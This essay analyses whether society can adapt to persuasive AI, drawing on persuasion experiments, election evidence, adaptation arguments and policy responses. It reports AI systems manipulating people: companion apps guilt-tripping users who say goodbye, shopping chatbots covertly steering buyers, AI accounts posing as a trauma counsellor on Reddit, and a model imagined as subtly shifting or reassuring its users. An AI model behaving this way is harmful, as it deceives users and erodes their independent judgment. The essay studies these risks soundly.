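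Companion apps can influence people even when they notice what the app is doing. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that popular apps often responded to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies kept people chatting, mostly out of curiosity or anger. They also made people more likely to say they would leave the app, so users may eventually abandon a companion that manipulates them too openly, but subtler manipulation would not provoke that reaction.

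These studies measured trust, attachment and time spent, but did not test whether a companion could change someone's political views more easily than a stranger. A companion probably could, since people generally find trusted sources more persuasive. The experiments with champion debaters all involved strangers, so they may underestimate how persuasive a familiar AI could be.

### Why is so little AI persuasion visible outside experiments?

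In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found almost no sign that AI had changed elections, though it arguably should have by now if it can out-argue champion debaters. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If late persuasion by AI had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls.

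Foreign influence operations have not done much better. In its first report on groups that used ChatGPT for such operations, OpenAI described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far these campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. This estimate conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because Linch's definition of persuasion includes getting attention, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe, while the experiments began only after a participant had agreed to talk.

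#### Lack of reach

Few people agree to talk with AI about politics. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9%) in one case were willing to discuss politics with AI.

When this many people refuse to reply, even a very strong effect on the rest could go undetected. Suppose AI moved everyone who replied to the campaign's texts by 12.9 points, as it did in the experiments. Since only 1.7% replied, the average change among all the voters the campaign contacted would be about 0.2 points (0.017 × 12.9). If voters then forgot as much as Hackenburg's participants did over the following months, the change would shrink to about 0.03 points. Nobody could detect that in an election where the polls were wrong by four points,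 so the midterm results can't show whether voters resisted AI's arguments.

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that attention is harder to get than agreement. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods. AI's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, which uses up most of the saving.

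Where people do want a debate, AI has persuaded them outside paid experiments. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly used AI accounts on a Reddit forum whose members post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. They lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor, and the study was widely seen as unethical. Since the users did not know they were talking to AI, the study can't show whether they would have resisted if they had known.

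#### Resistance

Ignoring a text message from a stranger is a kind of resistance. People have probably learned it from decades of junk mail, cold calls and spam, much as web users learned not to look at banner advertisements. The habit works against both people and AI models, before the sender can make any claim.

The habit of ignoring strangers and the difficulty of getting attention protect people only from AI that approaches them first. Jones and colleagues note that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, mostly to ask for information or practical guidance. These people start the conversation themselves and want an answer, so neither protection applies if the model favours one side or one product.

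#### Poor measurement

Some of the evidence that AI fails to persuade people is weaker than it looks. Simon reports that in a study of more than 42,000 British participants, conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. Advertisements are single messages, so the failure of AI-generated ones is weak evidence about AI conversations. OpenAI described only influence operations it had caught, and more skilful ones would be harder to find.

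Influence that isn't limited by how many people it can reach is also the hardest to notice. In the shopping study, only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot openly steered them, and only 15% did when it tried to be subtle. If a popular assistant did the same to millions of users, the effect might appear in sales figures, but few users would see any harm they could warn others about.

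## Can society be relied on to adapt to persuasive AI?

Society will probably adapt to persuasive AI to some extent, but people can't be relied on to learn to resist it in time without help. Even the companies and researchers most optimistic about adaptation mostly think it takes money and planning. They disagree with their critics mainly about how closely AI resembles earlier technologies.

### Who expects society to adapt?

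OpenAI argued in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that "society finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". It noted that daily life hardly changed when computers became able to hold a conversation, and expected daily life to stay surprisingly constant over the next few years. But it also described a possibility in which AI far more capable than people arrives faster than any earlier technology. Society might then struggle to adapt in the usual way, and ordinary regulation might not help much. In both cases OpenAI wanted an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, which grew to include protective software, technical standards, monitoring and emergency teams.

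OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded less confident a month later. Fore (2025) reports in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried* that he was concerned about the rate of change and said people needed "time to adapt".

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, which would give institutions time to adjust, though they do not think adjusting will be easy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that they should have made it clearer that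 society needs to prepare for gradual, widespread harms as well as catastrophes.

The essay *Always Account for Adaptation* puts more weight on changes that nobody organises. Its author remembers stocking up on beans in a Helsinki supermarket in early March 2020, when nobody else seemed worried about COVID. A week later the bean shelf was empty, and most countries soon responded, many of them aggressively. The author concluded that people who predict disasters often assume society won't change in response to a new danger. He predicts that if AI can argue convincingly for anything, people will stop treating a convincing argument as a reason to believe its conclusion. He accepts that adapting will be clumsy and involve losses. For example, people may no longer be able to trust a stranger's video of a news event.

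### The argument in four premises

A company that released a more persuasive model because it expected society to adapt would be using adaptation as a safety assumption, relying on it in place of some other protection. To justify this by pointing to history, the company would need four premises:

1. Past populations adapted to harmful technologies.
2. They did so by learning from the harm.
3. They did so in time and at a bearable cost.
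4. Persuasive AI is similar enough for the same thing to happen again.

Past populations adapted to harmful technologies only in some cases. Americans turned against cigarettes, and young people in Manhattan turned against crack. People tend to cite these successes, but there are also failures. Alcohol has been around for thousands of years and still kills about 2.6 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, and mass opioid addiction returned to the United States after a century.

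Learning was only one cause of these successes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of British pedestrians, who die on the roads less often than in the past, partly because they became more careful and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Similarly, Norwegians gambled less on slot machines because the government removed the machines.

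Legislators often act only after the public has learned about a harm, so a defender of the argument could reply that laws are a product of learning. But this makes laws part of how people adapted, so history doesn't support relying on adaptation instead of passing laws.

Whether the harm from smoking was bearable depends on whether we consider the people who died or the country as a whole. About 18 million Americans died early from smoking in the 50 years after the Surgeon General's report, but the country stayed rich and democratic, and its institutions survived to pass the laws that eventually helped. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could become permanent even if they go unchecked only briefly. Persuasive AI could cause such harm if someone used it to win power and then changed the rules on elections or the press so that nobody could undo the damage. There is no sign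 of this so far, but if it happened, society could no longer adapt by correcting its mistakes.

The most important disagreements are about whether AI is similar enough to what came before.

### Is there a limit to how persuasive AI can get?

If AI never becomes much more persuasive than a good salesperson, the defences people already have should work fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think humans are already close to the limit of what any persuader could achieve.

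The best recent experiments do not test this prediction, because they measure changes in survey answers, which have no consequences for the participant. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's views on policy more than professional canvassers did, even though the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

In their donation experiment, AI was better than the canvassers at getting people to donate and at getting donors to give more. But nobody could lose more than £1, and many people give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the same objection to an earlier test in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. A proper test would require researchers to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics board should allow. Evidence about AI's use in fraud may therefore be more informative.

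### Is AI changing too fast for people to learn?

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks speed is the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that societies took millennia to make fire reasonably safe and decades to do the same for electricity, but have only years to do it for AI.

AI's persuasiveness changed a lot between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues described the best language models as about as persuasive as humans. Two years later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. The most persuasive model in their study was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, before the study was published in June. OpenAI launched Astra, its most advanced model at the time, in early September, according to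 The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

About five months passed between the announcements of Mythos and Astra. If major models kept arriving at that rate, 12 would arrive in the five years it took young people in Manhattan to start rejecting crack, and 60 in the 25 years between the first major cancer studies and when American girls became less likely to start smoking. Even researchers would struggle to keep up, since Hackenburg and colleagues had to wait five to ten months to find out how long the effects of a conversation lasted.

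As models change, lessons about who controls a model and what that person or company wants should stay useful for longer than lessons about what its output looks like. Recognising AI by its clumsy phrasing will stop working once the phrasing improves, but someone who has learned that a chatbot may serve an advertiser's interests can apply that to any chatbot.

#### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to counting release dates, because people change their habits much more slowly than companies release software. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

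This argument works well for jobs but less well for persuasion. In a 40-hour week, 0.5% is 12 minutes, nearly as long as the 14-minute conversations that changed people's minds in the experiments. By December 2025, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), noting that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their point about attackers also applies to propagandists.

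#### Quick responses

COVID is better evidence that society can keep up. People changed how they shopped, worked and met each other within weeks, and governments did things that experts would have called impossible a year earlier. Operation Warp Speed, the American government's vaccine programme, was especially impressive. *Always Account for Adaptation* acknowledges that the response was late and that experts' advance plans were wrong about important things, including masks.

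But COVID was unusually easy to notice. People fell ill within days of infection, and officials published daily death counts. Governments also planned much of the response. The pandemic therefore shows that societies can act quickly against an obvious danger, but it is little evidence of how they would respond to harm they could not see.

### Do persuaders learn faster than the public?

Both the public and the people trying to persuade it learn from experience. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued that people have defended themselves against propaganda partly by learning to recognize it, but that AI may give persuaders much faster feedback. Earlier propagandists had to judge what worked from slow and unreliable signs, whereas an AI system can learn constantly from conversations with the whole population.

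An invented example shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose one wording of a sales pitch succeeds 10% of the time and another 11%. A company would need about 30,000 conversations to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take less than an hour at a million conversations a day. A customer might have a few hundred conversations in a year and never find out which ones had been misleading.

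Defenders can learn quickly too. Email providers use reports from millions of people to improve their spam filters, so one person's report helps protect everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar example from cybersecurity, where tools that search software for flaws have been far better than unaided humans for years. Although anyone can download these tools, including criminals, they have become a core part of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

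The company that runs an AI model has the most access to evidence of persuasion, because it can see the conversations. It is well placed to catch an outside group misusing the model, but if the company itself is steering its users, the public has no comparable data.

Persuaders also get fast feedback only when they can see the result. A shop can see within minutes whether someone bought the product, but a political campaign cannot see how anyone voted. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore stronger for advertising and fraud than for politics. Kokotajlo expected defences to improve too, and predicted a gradual shift in the persuaders' favour rather than a world driven insane by AI persuasion.

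### Will people stop trusting AI's arguments?

People have a good logical reason to discount what AI tells them. An argument is evidence for a claim only if true claims are more likely than false ones to have convincing arguments. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and people can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims but only 20% of false ones. Hearing such an argument should raise their estimate to 80%. But if AI can produce a convincing argument for any claim, hearing one from an AI should leave their estimate at 50%.

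*Always Account for Adaptation* argues that most people are already wary of persuasive arguments, because they know that someone can argue for almost anything. Clever teenagers discover to their frustration that good arguments rarely change anyone's mind. People rely instead on their own experience, trusted experts and their friends' recommendations. The paper adds that society copes even though text has always been easy to fake.

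In experiments, people did not discount AI's arguments much until someone warned them that the AI might be manipulative, and even then the arguments kept about half their effect.

General distrust also has a drawback. In the example, a person who ignores all arguments stays at 50% even when the claim is true, so AI could no longer talk anyone out of a conspiracy theory. The essay expresses the hope that competing AI models would respond by offering real, checkable evidence, but that would work only if people checked it.

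Some people will also adapt much later than others. A reader of *Always Account for Adaptation* replied that many people do not realise how good AI has become, and described a streamer who played an AI-generated quiz and kept praising the writing. Only one other person in the chat seemed to notice that it was AI-generated. This is only one anecdote, but people can become more resistant on average while some remain easy to persuade, much as problem gambling persisted in Sweden while most people gambled less. If nine in ten people learned to ignore manipulative AI, persuaders could target the tenth.

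### Would people know that AI had misled them?

Crack did its damage in public, but someone whom AI has misled may simply feel better informed, and may look that way to others.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman described a version of this problem in which nobody intends to persuade anyone. He imagined most of the world talking to a single model that keeps learning from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something". The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, worried less about this because, as a professor, he had found people hard to persuade.

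Cowen's experience fits the evidence that most mass persuasion fails. But students know that a lecturer is trying to convince them, and they hear the lecturer for only a few hours a week. Users would not feel that a model was persuading them if it moved their views on some question by one point a year.

Researchers might not notice either. They linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, but if almost everyone used the same AI model, they would have few non-users to compare with users. If everyone's opinions changed, researchers could attribute the change to anything else that happened in those years. They could still compare people who use different models, or ask each new version of a model the same questions and track how the answers change. The second method would show whether the answers had drifted, but not whether people believed them.

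*Always Account for Adaptation* replies that people would learn from smaller harms first. Many groups would like to bias AI models in their favour, for example by filling the internet with praise for their product in the hope that AI companies will train on it. If this worked, so many groups would do it that users would notice some of the failures. AI companies would then have to fix the problem, or customers would stop trusting the models. By the time a hostile government attempted something serious, people would already have learned to be careful.

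This is plausible where people soon find out that the advice was bad. But people can learn from small harms only if they recognise them as harms, and most participants in the shopping study never noticed that a chatbot was steering them.

#### Damage to judgment

Persuasion could also weaken the judgment people need in order to learn. Kokotajlo worried most that even a modest decline in how well a society reasons would make it worse at noticing and solving all its other problems. Such a society would also be slower to notice that AI was causing the decline.

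Several contributors to Imagining the Digital Future's *Epistemic Vigilance*, a collection of essays by experts, fear that this could happen without any manipulation. Erhardt Graeff, who teaches social and computer science, compares AI to satellite navigation, which has left many people worse at reading maps, and expects people to lose practice at moral reasoning in a similar way. Helen Edwards, who studies how people live with AI, thinks those who let it settle difficult questions may find they can no longer think without it. Neither offers data to support these predictions.

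A persuasive AI model could itself spread doubt about the harm it causes. Someone who asked it whether they relied on AI too much might get a reassuring answer. This was less of a problem with cigarettes, because tobacco companies had to pay for research and advertising to spread doubt about cancer, and smokers could hear the opposing evidence from their doctors.

But AI can also improve people's judgment, as it did when conversations with GPT-4 weakened belief in conspiracy theories. People who regularly use a well-designed model to check claims might become better at recognising manipulation. Whether AI weakens or strengthens their judgment probably depends on what companies train it to do, and users cannot easily see what that is.

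### Can AI models protect people from each other?

With several AI companies competing, a user could ask one model to check another. *Always Account for Adaptation* imagines people hearing equally brilliant arguments from two opposing sides' AIs, an hour apart, and then asking their own AI what it thinks. Rival models would also have a reason to expose each other's lies. The paper compares this to the case of Cambridge Analytica. Experts mostly doubt that the firm's targeted advertising swung the 2016 American election, partly because many other groups were using similar tactics.

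An AI adviser is probably the most useful defence that people lacked against earlier technologies. It is cheap, always available, and can reply as fast as a persuader. It can also check dozens of factual claims during a short conversation, which a person cannot do.

A rival AI can counter persuasion only for people who consult it. Suppose one AI shifts listeners' views by 12.9 points, as in the experiments, and a rival can cancel that shift completely. If only one listener in four hears the rival, the average shift is still 9.7 points (0.75 × 12.9). People may not seek out the other side, especially if the first AI flatters them.

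Kokotajlo expected that political and religious groups would use persuasive AI on outsiders and also on their own members, to strengthen their loyalty. Larger groups would have better tools because they would have more money and data. This might produce a few stronger, more unified ideologies rather than a balanced debate.

A reader replied to Kokotajlo that people seem to have misused print and radio less as more voices gained access to them. Kokotajlo answered that almost the whole world is already on social media, and that some people partly blame the printing press for Europe's religious wars. Both could be right, since more voices may eventually improve a new medium after it has done great damage.

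Rivals also cannot expose a bias they share. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when many products depend on the same AI model, a single weakness in it affects all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through millions of machines running Windows. An adviser built on the same model as the persuader might find nothing wrong with the persuader's arguments.

#### Secret, concentrated and sudden

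*Always Account for Adaptation* says adaptation could fail if AI capabilities were secret, concentrated in few hands and very sudden. The author thinks it would be hard to keep a capability in that state for long, because using it aggressively would reveal it. But the three conditions tend to occur together, which makes the combination more likely than if they were independent. If each had a 20% chance, all three would occur 0.8% of the time if they were independent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and 20% of the time if they always occurred together.

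Secrecy, concentration and suddenness would all make it harder for society to adapt to AI, but even without them, adaptation can be slow and people can be harmed in the meantime. Several competing companies sold cigarettes openly, and smoking spread over decades, but most people still took a very long time to refuse cigarettes.

### How could society plan its adaptation?

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which AI capabilities exist or who has them. They think society will need more of it because restricting AI gets harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

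Their framework follows the steps by which an AI system leads to damage. Someone uses the system dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Society can intervene before each step by avoiding the use, defending against the harm or remedying its effects. The table applies the framework to election manipulation, one of their examples.

| Step | What happens | Possible response |
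|---|---|---|
| Use | A group uses AI to mislead voters | Avoid: criminal penalties, checks that social media accounts belong to real people |
| Initial harm | Voters come to believe false things | Defend: public warnings, records of where an image came from, tools that detect AI-generated content |
| Wider effects | The result no longer reflects what voters want, and trust in elections falls | Remedy: open investigations or, in extreme cases, a new election |

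Several weak measures can together provide strong protection. Suppose a group plans to use AI accounts to talk to a million voters, and each conversation has a 5% chance of leaving the voter with a false belief. With no protection, the group would mislead 50,000 people. If identity checks blocked half of the accounts, that would fall to 25,000. If warnings then halved the chance that a conversation succeeded, it would fall to 12,500. If corrections before election day reached and convinced a fifth of those people, 10,000 would still be misled, 80% fewer than with no protection.

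But if extra accounts cost almost nothing, the group could respond by planning two million conversations instead and mislead 20,000 people. Identity checks are therefore much more useful if they make each account expensive as well as blocking some.

Remedies are the weakest part of the plan for dealing with persuasive AI. Bernardi and colleagues note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections, but they recommend reruns only when there is strong evidence of manipulation. A court can count forged ballots, but it could hardly establish how many people voted differently because of a private conversation with a chatbot.

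To keep adapting, a society has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call this capacity resilience. They expect adapting to AI to be harder than adapting to smoking, because AI's effects are less direct. They note that even with smoking, society took decades to act after the harm was widely understood.

#### Is cybersecurity a good model?

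OpenAI's comparison with cybersecurity is encouraging because people learned to live with the internet without restricting who could use it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at fixing it. They admit the adjustment was painful at first, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

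*Always Account for Adaptation* adds that few people suffer serious harm from hackers, even though most people's security is still poor. It takes this to mean that people could easily protect themselves much better if the threat grew. The same may be true of persuasion, since few people take simple precautions such as asking a second model.

The comparison with software security has an important weakness, because each person has to learn about a manipulative tactic separately, and many will forget it within weeks. When a company fixes a flaw in a web browser, an automatic update protects millions of people who have never heard of the problem. A company can also change its own AI model for all users at once, but that doesn't protect them from companies unwilling to do the same.

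### What have companies and governments done so far?

Most of the money has gone to dangers other than persuasion. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that Zaremba would lead work on AI resilience at its charitable foundation. By June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. None of these areas is specifically about persuasion, though research on young people could cover how chatbots influence them.

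In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to helping essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. By comparison, OpenAI and Microsoft's 2024 fund to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI was worth $2 million.

Some newer spending may indirectly help people resist persuasion by AI. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 American nonprofits, with local journalism among the priorities. Good local reporting gives people a way to check what a chatbot tells them, but the grants are meant to help these nonprofits explore how AI could strengthen their own work.

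Defence against cyberattacks may get more funding than defence against persuasion because the damage is easier to see. When a hospital loses its computers, the staff know at once that something is wrong and can say what they need. It is also hard to decide what a defence against persuasion should stop, since the same skills can sell a bad product or convince someone to see a doctor.

Expert bodies recommend protecting the public from manipulation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes teaching people to avoid AI propaganda, scams and fake content among its goals for resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for tools to detect AI-generated content, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Such tools could help people spot fake videos, but they would do less to protect people from persuasion by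 an assistant they already know is AI.

A few laws address persuasion directly. The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. That may be hard to prove when the people affected have not noticed the manipulation. A California law that took effect in 2019 made it illegal to use a hidden bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but it does not cover AI that is identified as AI.

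Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' efforts to build resilience "underwhelming" so far. They blame this partly on how many people have to cooperate. A president may need only to sign an order to restrict an AI company, but resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and schools, hospitals and local governments to change what they do.

Companies could give people more time to adapt by releasing powerful models in stages, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best restricted ones. A few months is enough time to test how persuasive a new model is and warn the public about it, but far too little for a younger generation to learn from how the model affected the generation before them.
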